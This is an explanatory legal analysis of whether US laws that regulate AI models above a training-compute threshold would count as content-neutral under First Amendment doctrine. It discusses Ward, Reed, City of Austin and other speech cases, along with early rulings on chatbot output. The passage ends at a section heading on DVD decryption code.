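# Compute Thresholds for AI Models and the Content-Neutrality Test in US Free Speech Law

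## Compute thresholds and the free speech test they may face

Some artificial intelligence laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. This cutoff, called a compute threshold, is a number of arithmetic operations, and it is the same whether a model writes poetry or computer viruses. In the United States, such a law may still have to pass a free speech test. The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and courts applying it ask why a legislature drew a line as well as where the line falls. Legislators who regulate the largest models often worry about what those models could explain, such as how to make a pathogen or attack a computer network.

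### Training compute as a legal cutoff

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. (FLOP here is an amount of work. The near-identical "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, the speed of a chip.) A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training consists of feeding it text in small pieces called tokens and nudging the parameters so that it predicts the next piece better. For the common kinds of language model, a good estimate of the total is

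$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). Working backward to find how each parameter should change takes about four more.

Training a model with one trillion parameters ($10^{12}$) on about 16.7 trillion tokens ($1.67 \times 10^{13}$) takes about $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is six times the product of the two numbers. A chip that sustained $10^{15}$ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to do this, and 30,000 of them in parallel would need between five and six weeks. A model half the size trained on twice as much text would require the same amount of computation. The subject of the text doesn't affect the result, because the formula includes only the number of parameters and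 the number of tokens. Training the original model on the same number of tokens taken entirely from sonnets would also take about $10^{26}$ FLOP.

It is also only an estimate. It omits some operations whose number grows with the length of the passage the model reads at once. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the correct parameter count is the number used per token.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, used $10^{26}$ as its main cutoff, and California's law on frontier models (the most powerful ones) uses it too. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, and all three states focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

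Legislators use compute largely because it is convenient. A developer knows roughly how many parameters and tokens it plans to use, so it can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. A regulator can check the figure without testing the model. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, so compute can serve as a proxy for capability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer attention. It also discusses other measures, including risk estimates and direct evaluations of what a model can do.

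A law based on direct evaluations rather than compute might impose duties on any model that scores above a set mark on a test of practical virology. Someone would have to write and run the test, and nobody could know a model's score until the model existed. Unlike a compute threshold, the law would also name a subject of speech in its text.

### Content-based and content-neutral laws

American courts sort laws that restrict speech into two classes. A content-based law regulates speech because of what is said. If a city bans campaign speeches over loudspeakers in its parks, a police officer has to listen to the words to know whether anyone broke the law. A content-neutral law applies regardless of what is said, such as a city's ban on all loudspeakers after ten at night.

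Most content-based laws face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In practice, the law must be the least restrictive way to achieve its goal, and few laws survive, as AEI's *AI speech is protected but not immune from liability* explains in applying the test to chatbots. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary, but not that it be the least restrictive option.

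The gap between the two tests is so wide that the classification often decides the case. In December 2025 a federal judge, Robert Pitman, blocked a Texas law on age verification in app stores shortly before it was due to take effect. Pitman found that the law probably imposed content-based restrictions (JURIST, *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law*, 2025). Texas therefore had to prove that it had used the least restrictive means available, and it failed.

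The same thing could happen to a compute threshold. A court would almost certainly accept that preventing an engineered pandemic is a compelling interest, so the dispute would be over how well the law fits that interest. Under strict scrutiny, a developer could ask why the state burdened every model above the threshold, including models that can't answer virology questions, when it might have restricted only the dangerous answers. That objection would be much weaker under intermediate scrutiny.

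Like the ban on late-night loudspeakers, a compute threshold is facially neutral, meaning that its text draws no line by subject or message. But under *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) and *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), even a facially neutral law counts as content-based if the government cannot justify it without reference to content. Suppose that two states pass identically worded statutes imposing duties on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. One legislature explains that giant training runs strain the electric grid, and the other that models of this size may teach people to make pathogens. A court might review the two statutes under different tests, because the second state's justification depends on the information that models can convey.

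### Whether models and their outputs are speech

The question of content neutrality arises only if the law burdens protected speech. A weight limit for trucks gets no First Amendment review, even though some trucks carry newspapers. Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment covers AI models at all. According to Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, some hold that it protects AI output at least through users' rights to receive information and create their own speech, while others would give the output no such protection.

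Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) make an influential argument for protecting AI output in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They argue that corporations have free speech rights, and that a company that shapes a model to fit its own preferences is using it to speak. They concede that a model may well produce sentences nobody at the company could have predicted, but they think courts may never need to resolve this difficulty, since the company's users have First Amendment rights too. Volokh (2024) later restated the position in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, writing that AI output probably has the protection that human writing generally has, and is subject to the same exceptions, such as defamation.

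Much of the case for First Amendment protection rests on the rights of users. At a panel on AI and speech held by NetCaucus (2026) in September 2026, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice, a technology trade group, put the argument most simply: an American has a First Amendment right to read Aristotle, even though Aristotle himself has no First Amendment rights. Barthold's next argument fits compute thresholds more closely. He said that a state would violate the First Amendment if it taxed a newspaper's ink and paper instead of censoring its articles, and that a language model is likewise a tool for speech. A compute threshold puts duties on the model's developer rather than restricting particular answers, so a developer who challenged one would probably need an argument of this kind.

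Barthold deliberately put the developers' own rights third. These rights would cover choices such as whether a model has a sense of humor and how hard it pushes back when a user is wrong. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, on the same panel, was more guarded. She said that some of what developers do is expressive, but a lot of it is not, and that it is hard to tell which is which.

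Paradis (2024) goes further in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, starting from *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). In that case, a majority of the Supreme Court said that social media companies exercise protected editorial judgment when they moderate and arrange other people's posts. If that is right about feeds, Paradis reasons, it is hard to see why a company that shapes a model's answers should have less protection.

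The main opposing argument, made by Salib (2024) in the Washington University Law Review, is that no one communicates when a model produces text. The model has no constitutional rights. Its developers built it to produce nearly anything, so a given output conveys no message of theirs, and the user did not compose the answer. Salib concludes that AI output belongs, at most, in the less protected categories of First Amendment law. Salib also argues that safety laws will have to limit what models can "say", and that full protection would make those limits very hard to defend in court.

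Others reach Salib's conclusion through different arguments, which Lawfare groups as the "no-speech position". Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty", because no human speaker knows its content when the model produces it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models lack communicative intent. Navaroli (2026) notes in *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* that the certainty test would also strip protection from the output of other machine-learning systems, including spam filters.

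These arguments substantially weaken the claim that a model's output is the company's own speech, but they do less to weaken the claim that readers have a right to receive it. A right to receive information does not obviously require a speaker who has rights, which was Barthold's point about Aristotle. Salib's side can reply that Aristotle at least meant something by his words. The central question is probably whether that matters to a listener's right.

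A threshold law might also restrict the release of a model's weights (the values of its parameters at the end of training). Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishes weights from source code. Humans use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It draws a comparison with construction, where building plans communicate ideas between architects, engineers and masons, but the functional parts of the building get no protection. The question remains open, and Trevino and Nikolich (2026) revisit it in *Securing the Weights*. Even if Rozenshtein is right, his argument does not defeat users' claim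 to read a model's answers, because they can do so without having the weights.

The courts have said little so far. The most discussed ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal trial court in Florida in May 2025. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company behind Character.AI, an app in which users talk with chatbot characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's speech. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer vendor in an earlier case could assert the rights of young male customers. But the company first had to show that the output was speech, and it had relied mostly on analogies to video games and social media. Conway wanted to know how the output resembled those things, since video games, for instance, are protected because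 they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

Conway turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurrence in *Moody*, in which Barrett contrasted two ways of filtering posts. An algorithm that removes posts favoring a particular position carries out its owners' choice. If the owners instead tell a language model to remove whatever is "hateful", it is less clear that any person made an expressive choice about a given post. Conway thought the chatbot's output looked more like the second case and was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

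This gives the no-speech position only limited support, because Conway declined to decide the question at the first stage of the case, and a trial court's order binds no other court. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage" and imagines the defense lawyers reading them as an invitation to try again later. The parties settled before the court gave a final answer. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) attacks the ruling as contrary to "law and logic".

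Courts had still given no definitive guidance by July 2026, according to Navaroli. The issue has come up again in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her argument that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense.

Two challenges to state laws have also produced rulings. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused in August to block California's rules on personalized social media feeds, which TikTok, Meta and Google had challenged on behalf of themselves and their users. Those rules govern how platforms select posts, not text that a model writes.

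The other, closer challenge came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which sued in July 2026 over a Minnesota law against AI tools that make fake nude images of people. xAI called the law a content-based restriction on speech. The trial court refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. An appeals court then blocked the law temporarily, as MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported in October. Even a final win for xAI would settle only part of the question for compute thresholds, because the Minnesota law's text describes the forbidden images.

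The rest of this analysis assumes that the First Amendment gives at least some protection to making or using large models, if only through the rights of people who read the models' output. Without that protection, a court would not need to decide whether a compute threshold is content-neutral.

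## Ward and Reed: judging a neutral rule by its justification

The modern rule that a court may examine the justification for a neutrally worded law comes from *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), a Supreme Court case about loud music in Central Park.

### The bandshell case

Rock Against Racism, a group that promoted antiracist views, held a yearly program of speeches and rock music at the Central Park bandshell from 1979 through 1986. The bandshell faces the Sheep Meadow, a lawn that New York City had set aside for quiet activities like reading, and the apartments of Central Park West are just beyond the park. People in both places complained about the noise. The group used its own sound equipment and didn't always cooperate when officials asked it to lower the volume. In 1984 the city measured the sound at the edge of the concert ground and issued two citations during the show. The power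 was eventually shut off, and the crowd became abusive. The next year the city refused a permit, the group sued, and the two sides reached an agreement that let the concert go ahead.

In March 1986 the city issued new rules for the bandshell. Every sponsor now had to use the Parks Department's sound system, run by a technician the city hired. Officials had considered a fixed decibel limit, but the effect of a given level on listeners changes with air temperature, foliage and audience size. Besides limiting noise, they wanted audiences to be able to hear the performance. Some sponsors had brought weak equipment, or technicians who couldn't mix sound outdoors, and people who couldn't hear had become unruly.

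Whoever runs a mixing board controls both the volume and the mix, which is the balance between treble and bass or between the singer and the guitars. The mix is part of the music. Rock Against Racism argued that by seeking good "quality" of sound, the city was taking artistic control of the concert and enforcing an official idea of what good sound is. If that was right, the city's reason for the rule depended on the content of the performance.

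Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five of the nine Justices, rejected the argument, and Justice Harry Blackmun agreed only with the result. Kennedy said that the city's interest in controlling noise had nothing to do with content. Its interest in sound quality might have been harder to defend, but the city had expressly disclaimed any wish to impose its own taste, and the trial court had found that the technician left the mix to the sponsor. On that record, "quality" meant only that everyone in the concert ground could hear and that bad mixing didn't lead to more noise. Kennedy added that a government would raise "serious First Amendment concerns" if it imposed subjective mixing standards for purely aesthetic reasons, but he left that question for another case.

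Since the rule was content-neutral, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld it. The appeals court had struck it down because less intrusive methods, such as a device that limits the volume, might have worked. Kennedy replied that a content-neutral rule doesn't have to be the least intrusive one available.

Courts now cite the case for Kennedy's description of a neutral regulation as one "justified without reference to the content of the regulated speech". The Court had used these words since a 1976 case on drug advertising, and Kennedy emphasized "justified". A rule can therefore burden some speakers much more than others and still be neutral. The bandshell rule affected a rock band more than it would have affected a string quartet, but people in the Sheep Meadow would have wanted quiet whatever the songs were about. A rough test is whether someone can state the whole reason for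 a rule without mentioning what anyone is saying. "Amplified music disturbs people in the meadow" passes, but "protest songs disturb people in the meadow" fails because it refers to what the songs are about.

Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Justices William Brennan and John Paul Stevens, dissented but agreed that the rule was "indisputably" content-neutral, because it applied to everyone who used the bandshell, whatever their message. He mainly objected that the majority had made the narrow tailoring requirement meaningless. The city could have punished performers who were too loud, and it admitted that it chose not to enforce its general noise ordinance. He also considered the rule a prior restraint (censorship before anyone has spoken) and compared the city's monopoly on sound equipment to the English government's monopoly on printing presses in the 16th and 17th centuries.

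In a footnote, Marshall objected to one of the precedents behind the majority's test, *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986). In that case, the Court had treated a zoning law for adult cinemas as content-neutral because the city said it was concerned about their effect on the surrounding neighborhood, even though the law singled out cinemas by the films they showed. Marshall feared that using this approach for other kinds of speech would encourage "widespread official censorship". If a benign reason is enough to make a law neutral, a legislature can single out the speech it wants to restrict as long as it offers such a reason.

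### Reed puts the text first

The town of Gilbert, Arizona, offered more or less that defense a generation later. Gilbert required a permit for outdoor signs but exempted 23 categories, each with its own limits. Signs with an ideological message could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while signs directing people to a church service or similar event could be only six square feet and had to come down within an hour of the event's end. A small church moved its services around because it had no building, and it put out signs every week to tell people where to go. The town cited it twice. The appeals court upheld the sign code as content-neutral because the town didn't disagree with the church's message and had other reasons for its rules.

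In the Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for six Justices that this analysis had skipped the first step, which is to look at the text of the law. If the text distinguishes speech by its message, strict scrutiny applies even if the government's intentions were good. Gilbert's sign code plainly did so. Thomas pointed out that the town would apply different rules to a sign for a book club on John Locke, a sign urging a vote for one of Locke's followers, and a sign setting out one of Locke's ideas.

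A court asks the questions from *Ward* only if the law's text is neutral. Thomas described "a separate and additional category" of facially neutral laws that still count as content-based, either because the government cannot justify them without reference to the content of the speech or because it adopted them out of disagreement with the message. Armijo (2017), in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert: Relax, Everybody*, calls this procedure a "First Amendment Two-Step". After *Reed*, the government's reasons can make a facially neutral law count as content-based, but they cannot make a facially content-based law count as neutral. Marshall's worry about *Renton* loses much of its force under this rule.

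Thomas did not have to apply the second step, because Gilbert's code had already failed the first. The sentence setting out the second step matters most for compute thresholds, but it played no part in deciding Reed, the case that gave it its present form.

That sentence contains two separate tests, one about the law's justification and one about disagreement with the message. In *Ward*, Kennedy called disagreement the "principal inquiry" and mentioned justification a few lines later, as though both described the same thing. Thomas joined them with "or", so either one is enough to make a law content-based. This matters for a compute threshold because a state can fear weapons instructions, such as a recipe for a pathogen, because they are correct, without disagreeing with them.

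A law can fail the justification half of the test even if legislators had no hostility to any message. If they justify a compute threshold by saying that models of this size may tell people how to make a pathogen, their reason refers to the content of the models' output. A developer challenging the law would probably rely mainly on this argument. The state would reply that it was regulating a danger and not a message, and the court would have to decide how to treat communicative harm, which is harm that occurs because an audience understands speech and acts on it.

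### City of Austin and the "impermissible" purpose

The Supreme Court returned to both steps in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022). Austin banned new signs that advertised anything not on the same site, which covers most billboards, and didn't let owners convert existing ones to digital displays. Signs about things on the same site could be digital. A billboard company sued. The appeals court ruled for the company, reasoning that the rule was content-based because an official has to read a sign to know whether it is about something on the premises.

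Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for five Justices, called this reading of *Reed* "too extreme". Officials had to read the signs, but only to find out where the advertised thing was. The rule treated a political sign and a restaurant sign the same way.

A compute threshold should pass this part of the test more easily than Austin's rule did, since a regulator can count operations without reading the model's output. Sotomayor warned that a legislature can't make a rule content-neutral by replacing an obvious subject-matter line with a "proxy" based on function or purpose that achieves the same result, and a developer could argue that compute is such a proxy. Legislators do use compute as a proxy, but for general capability, so the threshold doesn't sort models by subject. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would cover a model trained with that much compute only on sonnets, but not one trained with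 less compute only on virology papers.

The facial ruling did not end the case. Sotomayor wrote that a neutral restriction "may be content based" if there is evidence of an "impermissible purpose or justification" behind it. The trial court had found no such evidence, and no sign that the city's stated concern for safety and appearance was a pretext. As in *Reed*, the Justices stated this second step without applying it. The appeals court had never reached the question, so they sent it back without expressing a view.

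The word "impermissible" could matter a good deal. *Reed* covers laws that cannot be justified without reference to content, whether or not that reference is improper. A state defending a compute threshold could argue that *City of Austin* narrowed this rule to impermissible purposes, and that preventing a manufactured epidemic is not one. The developer could reply that, earlier in the same opinion, Sotomayor called the city's distinction neutral "absent a content-based purpose or justification", without the word "impermissible". She also cited *Reed* for the later sentence and did not indicate that she was changing *Reed*'s rule. The developer probably has the better argument, but the Court has left enough room for a judge to rule for the state.

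### Three meanings of "justified"

None of these opinions explains exactly what it means to justify a law. There are at least three possibilities:

- The justification is the interest that the government's lawyers assert in court.
- The justification is the legislature's actual motive for passing the law.
- A law is justified without reference to content if any content-free reason could support it, whether or not anyone had that reason in mind.

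*Ward* comes out the same way under each of these tests. In court, the city gave noise control and adequate amplification as its reasons, and Kennedy found both neutral. On motive, the trial judge found after five days of testimony that the city had chosen its sound contractor out of "a desire to obtain top-flight sound equipment and experienced operators". That finding concerns the choice of contractor more than the decision to have the rule, and after years of quarrels someone in the Parks Department may well have held a grudge against the group. But a grudge over noise would not show hostility to the group's antiracist message. The any-reason test is the easiest to meet, since a wish for quiet is a content-free reason and would have been enough even if nobody at the city had thought of it.

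The three no longer coincide if the facts change slightly. Suppose the city had wanted to improve the music by having its own technician choose the mix, and a court treated taste in mixing as content, as Kennedy hinted but did not decide.

| Facts | Interest asserted in court | Actual motive | Any content-free reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ward* as it happened | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| The city wants better mixes and says so in court | Content-based | Content-based | Neutral |
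| The city wants better mixes but tells the court it wants quiet | Neutral | Content-based | Neutral |

A compute threshold could fall into any of these rows. If the legislature is worried only about the electric grid, the law belongs in the same row as the real city's. If the legislature fears that models will teach people to make pathogens, and the attorney general tells the judge so, the law belongs in the second row. If the legislature has that fear but the attorney general cites electricity use instead, the law belongs in the third row, and its classification depends on whether the judge looks for the legislature's actual reason.

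The any-reason test has some support in *Reed*, where Thomas wrote of laws that "cannot be" justified without reference to content. Read literally, those words cover only laws for which no neutral reason is possible. But a competent lawyer can nearly always think of a neutral reason for a neutral text, so on this reading the rule would catch almost nothing. It also fits badly with what the Court did in *Ward*. Once Kennedy had found noise control to be neutral, he could have stopped there. He went on to examine the second reason, and to say what would have been troubling about it on other facts. (Because he found both reasons neutral, he did not have to decide what happens when only one of them is.)

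*United States v. Eichman* (1990), which Thomas cites in *Reed*, is even harder to reconcile with the any-reason test. The Court struck down a federal law against damaging the American flag, even though the text contained no explicit limit based on content, because the interest the government asserted was related to suppressing expression. Fire safety would have been a reason unrelated to content for at least the ban on burning, but the Court did not supply that reason for the government.

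Thomas also cites *Clark v. Community for Creative Non-Violence* (1984), in which the Court reached the opposite result and upheld a ban on camping. Demonstrators had wanted to sleep in parks near the White House to draw attention to homelessness. The government wanted to keep the parks attractive and intact, and camping damages them regardless of the campers' message.

Choosing between the asserted interest and the actual motive is harder. In *Eichman*, the Court looked to the asserted interest. But Thomas describes both of *Ward*'s questions, including the one about justification, as inquiries into "governmental motive", and Sotomayor's reference to "evidence" of what "underpins" a restriction suggests that a court may look past the lawyers' briefs. The trial judge in Austin took a middle course, starting from the city's stated reasons and then asking whether they were a pretext. Most judges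 would probably do the same with a compute threshold. The legislative record would then be important, and courts have been inconsistent about how much of it they will consider.

### Kagan's theory of motive

In *Private Speech, Public Purpose* (1996), Elena Kagan, then a law professor and later a Supreme Court Justice, explained why courts should care about a government's reasons. She argued that First Amendment doctrine is best understood as "a kind of motive-hunting". Because legislatures can easily invent respectable motives and judges have trouble discovering the real ones, courts use objective tests instead of asking about motive directly. On this view, the law treats content-based rules with suspicion because a government that wants to silence an idea will usually write a rule of that kind. Kagan claimed only that the doctrine reads as though the Justices had planned this, not that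 they had.

Her main example is *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992). St. Paul had charged a teenager with burning a cross on a Black family's property, under an ordinance that the state's highest court had interpreted to cover only "fighting words" about race, religion and a few other subjects. A city may ban all fighting words, which are insults that tend to provoke immediate violence, but the Supreme Court struck down this ordinance, which banned only some of them.

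Kagan considers three explanations. The Court can't have been protecting speakers' opportunities to speak, since a total ban would have silenced more people. The idea that it was protecting a balanced public debate isn't convincing either, because fighting words add little to debate and racists had plenty of other ways to make their case. The remaining explanation is that the Court was suspicious about why the city had picked these particular insults. The majority opinion did point to the city's own brief, which said the law showed that such speech "is not condoned by the majority".

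Kagan also lists the forbidden motives. A government may not restrict speech because it disapproves of an idea, because the idea threatens officials' hold on power, or because other citizens find it wrong or offensive. Nor may it favor ideas it likes. Fear that someone will follow laboratory instructions is not on the list. Kagan concedes that the line between hostility to an idea and concern about harm "may be exceedingly fine", but a protocol for growing a virus is far from the difficult cases. A judge who followed her theory would probably see little wrong with a compute threshold that a legislature adopted from fear of pathogens, though one who read *Reed* literally might subject the same law to strict scrutiny.

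Kagan took a similar view in *Reed* itself. In a separate opinion, she agreed that Gilbert's sign code was invalid and said that it could not pass "even the laugh test". But she would have reserved strict scrutiny for cases with a realistic possibility that the government was suppressing ideas. Only Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Stephen Breyer joined her. Breyer still argued in *City of Austin* that the reasoning in *Reed* was wrong and that courts should treat content discrimination as a rule of thumb.

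In his majority opinion in *Reed*, Thomas rejected the idea that motive is what counts. Innocent motives don't remove the danger of a content-based law, he wrote, because later officials may use it against speech they dislike. The First Amendment forbids abridging speech, without reference to motive. This argument weakens Kagan's position less than it seems to, because a fear of what later officials will want to suppress is itself a fear about motives, and she already treats the text of a law as a stand-in for motives that judges can't see.

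Theories that look at a law's effects are a bigger problem for Kagan. She discusses Martin Redish, who would have courts ask how much a law reduces the total amount of information and opinion that reaches people, and Alexander Meiklejohn, who cared about the quality of public debate. By either measure, two identical compute thresholds do the same damage, even if one legislature was concerned about electricity and the other about pathogens. Both laws put the same duties on the same developers, and if those duties delay a model, the same readers go without its answers. A test that treats the two laws differently also rewards a legislature for not stating its concerns.

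Kagan's article gives two reasons why a law's motive matters. Badly motivated laws tend to have bad effects, so motive is evidence about consequences. Regardless of consequences, people may also be entitled to a government that doesn't regard their ideas as something to stamp out. Both reasons are persuasive when a legislature despises an opinion, but they are much weaker for a law about dangerous biology, where the state doesn't object to anyone's ideas and only fears what a few readers might do with the facts.

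## Harm that comes from what an audience learns

If a state defends a compute threshold by pointing to dangerous knowledge (information that would help someone cause mass harm), a court applying *Reed*'s second step has to decide whether that reason refers to content. In similar cases, the Supreme Court's answer has mostly depended on how the harm comes about. A legislature can describe noise, litter or a blocked sidewalk without mentioning what anyone said, but it usually can't describe communicative harm that way, because such harm happens only because someone understands the speech. Most of the leading cases are about insult and offense, though, so it isn't obvious how they apply to laboratory instructions.

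### Adult theaters and secondary effects

The decision most favorable to governments is *Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the zoning case that Marshall criticized in *Ward*. Renton, a city just south of Seattle, had no adult theaters when its mayor suggested zoning rules for them in 1980. The city council held hearings, looked at Seattle's experience with such theaters, and banned them within 1,000 feet of homes, churches and parks. A company that had bought two downtown theaters to show adult films then sued.

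Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, relied on the trial court's finding that the council's "predominate concerns" were the theaters' secondary effects on the neighborhood, such as crime and falling property values, not the films themselves. Justice Lewis Powell had given a reason to believe such claims in an earlier case about Detroit. He wrote that a city that objected to the films would have tried to close the theaters or limit their number, not just regulate their location. The Court upheld Renton's ordinance as content-neutral.

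Unlike Renton's ordinance, a compute threshold doesn't single out a subject in its text, so *Renton* matters here mainly for its account of which harms are unrelated to content. Crime near an adult theater depends on the films in the sense that they attract the customers, but nobody supposed that the customers were committing crimes by applying what they had learned inside. A bar that drew the same crowd at the same hours would presumably have caused similar trouble.

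If someone used a language model's answer to carry out an attack with an engineered pathogen, the harm would depend on the answer's content, since an answer on an unrelated subject would not have led to the attack. That dependence distinguishes the attack from the secondary effects in Renton, though a state might compare the two because crime was one of Renton's concerns and the victims in both cases are bystanders.

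### When the harm is the audience's reaction

The Court considered that kind of argument two years later in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of a foreign embassy if they tended to bring that country's government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". The protesters who sued wanted to carry signs such as "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy and "STOP THE KILLING" outside Nicaragua's. City officials compared the law to Renton's and said their real concern was a secondary effect, the affront to diplomats whose dignity international law required the United States to protect.

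Justice Sandra Day O'Connor rejected the comparison in her opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). She wrote that listeners' reactions are not secondary effects, and that Renton's ordinance would also have been content-based if the city had acted to prevent psychological damage to people who watched the films. She listed reasons the officials could have given but hadn't, including congestion, blocked entrances, visual clutter and the security of the embassies. The Court struck down the ban on signs because a less restrictive law was available, one that Congress had used to protect diplomats elsewhere in the country by forbidding people to harass, threaten or intimidate them.

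Only two other Justices joined O'Connor's discussion of secondary effects. Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall also agreed with her about listeners' reactions, making five of the eight Justices who took part, but they wanted the Court to drop the *Renton* approach altogether. A bigger limitation in applying the case to a compute threshold is that the embassy law was content-based on its face, since it banned critical signs and allowed friendly ones.

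*United States v. Eichman* (1990), the flag case that Thomas cited in *Reed*, involved a law with much more neutral wording. The Court had struck down a Texas flag-burning law in 1989, and Congress responded with a federal law punishing anyone who "knowingly mutilates, defaces, physically defiles, burns" or tramples a flag. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Eichman*, Congress hoped courts would consider the law neutral because it didn't mention offensiveness. The government said it was protecting the flag's physical integrity.

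The government argued that it had an interest in protecting the physical integrity of privately owned flags because the flag is a national symbol. Brennan, writing for five Justices, reasoned that secretly destroying a flag in a basement does not affect the symbol. The harm that worried Congress required an audience that saw the burning and understood it, so intermediate scrutiny did not apply.

The basement example suggests testing other laws by asking whether the harm would remain if the audience did not understand the expression. If it would, the justification is probably neutral. A developer could use this test against a compute threshold, although *Eichman* is an imperfect precedent. Brennan also pointed out that words in the flag law such as "defiles" suggest disrespect, and that the law exempted people who disposed of worn-out flags. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations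 and contains no similar hints.

*McCullen v. Coakley* (2014) illustrates the difference between neutral and content-based reasons for restricting speech. Massachusetts had made it a crime, with some exceptions, to stand on a public sidewalk within 35 feet of the entrance to an abortion clinic. The challengers included women who approached patients for quiet conversations about alternatives to abortion. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, accepted that the state was concerned with safety and access to the clinics, and noted that a crowd blocks a doorway regardless of what its members say. But he said the law would not have been neutral if the state had been concerned with the direct impact of speech on its audience, such as offense or discomfort to patients. The Court still struck down the law under intermediate scrutiny because it burdened far more speech than the state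 needed to restrict.

A state could argue that these cases cover only speech that hurts its listeners' feelings. The speech harms the diplomat and the patient themselves, and the harm is complete as soon as they react. Learning how to grow a virus does not harm the learner, and the state only wants to protect other people from what the learner does next. The difference is real, but it probably helps the state more in showing that its interest is compelling than in showing that its reason is neutral, because the danger still depends on what the text says and on a reader who understands it.

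### Teaching terrorists international law

The speech at issue in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) was teaching. Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly provide "material support" to a foreign terrorist organization. The term covers training and expert advice as well as money, weapons and explosives. The Humanitarian Law Project, a human rights group, wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, or PKK, to resolve disputes peacefully under international law and to petition the United Nations. Some other plaintiffs wanted to help the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka. Both groups were on the government's list of terrorist organizations.

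Elena Kagan, then Solicitor General, argued that the law regulated conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, so intermediate scrutiny was enough. Roberts, writing for six Justices, disagreed. The plaintiffs wanted to talk to these groups, and whether they could do so "depends on what they say". The law made it a crime for them to teach a "specific skill" or give advice based on "specialized knowledge", but not to pass on only general knowledge.

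Roberts accepted that the law might generally regulate conduct, since most material support isn't speech. He compared it to the law in *Cohen v. California* (1971), an ordinary ban on disturbing the peace. California had applied that ban to a man for wearing a jacket because of its vulgar slogan against the draft. A law that covers many kinds of conduct can therefore be content-based as applied to a particular speaker.

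Roberts said that the Court had to apply "a more demanding standard" than intermediate scrutiny, but he did not call that standard strict scrutiny. Later Court opinions have counted the case among the few in which a speech restriction survived strict scrutiny. Cole (2013), who argued the case for the plaintiffs, points out that all nine Justices agreed with his clients that intermediate scrutiny was not enough. The government had not argued that the law could pass a stricter test.

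The plaintiffs lost anyway, by six votes to three. Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help frees up a group's other resources for violence, makes the group look more legitimate, and strains relations with allies such as Turkey, which was fighting the PKK. He added that the PKK might use its new legal skills to threaten and manipulate. He gave weight to findings by Congress and to a State Department affidavit on these factual questions, because courts have little expertise in national security. He stressed that the law left people free to say whatever they liked about the groups, as long as they acted independently.

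People who worry about AI and biology draw a similar distinction between specialized and general knowledge. A model that summarizes a textbook adds little to the danger, while one that can explain why a particular experiment keeps failing might add a lot. If a statute imposed duties on a developer whenever its model gave that kind of explanation, *Humanitarian Law Project* would be a strong precedent for calling the statute content-based.

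The case is weaker precedent against a bare compute threshold. The material support law restricted teaching based on its content, although several of the government's reasons had little to do with content. For example, free legal training saves a group money whatever is taught. If a legislature adopts a compute threshold because it fears dangerous knowledge, the threshold itself is content-neutral but the reason for it is not. The developer could still cite Roberts's opinion for the point that passing on a skill counts as communicating a message, but it would need *Reed*'s second step for the rest of its argument.

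A state that lost the argument about neutrality could still cite the outcome to show that a law restricting useful knowledge can survive a demanding test. But the material support law covered only speech that people coordinated with designated terrorist groups or addressed to them, while a compute threshold affects every user of a large model. A state legislature might also get less deference than Congress and the State Department did, since the Court relied partly on the federal government's role in foreign affairs.

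### Code that unlocks a DVD

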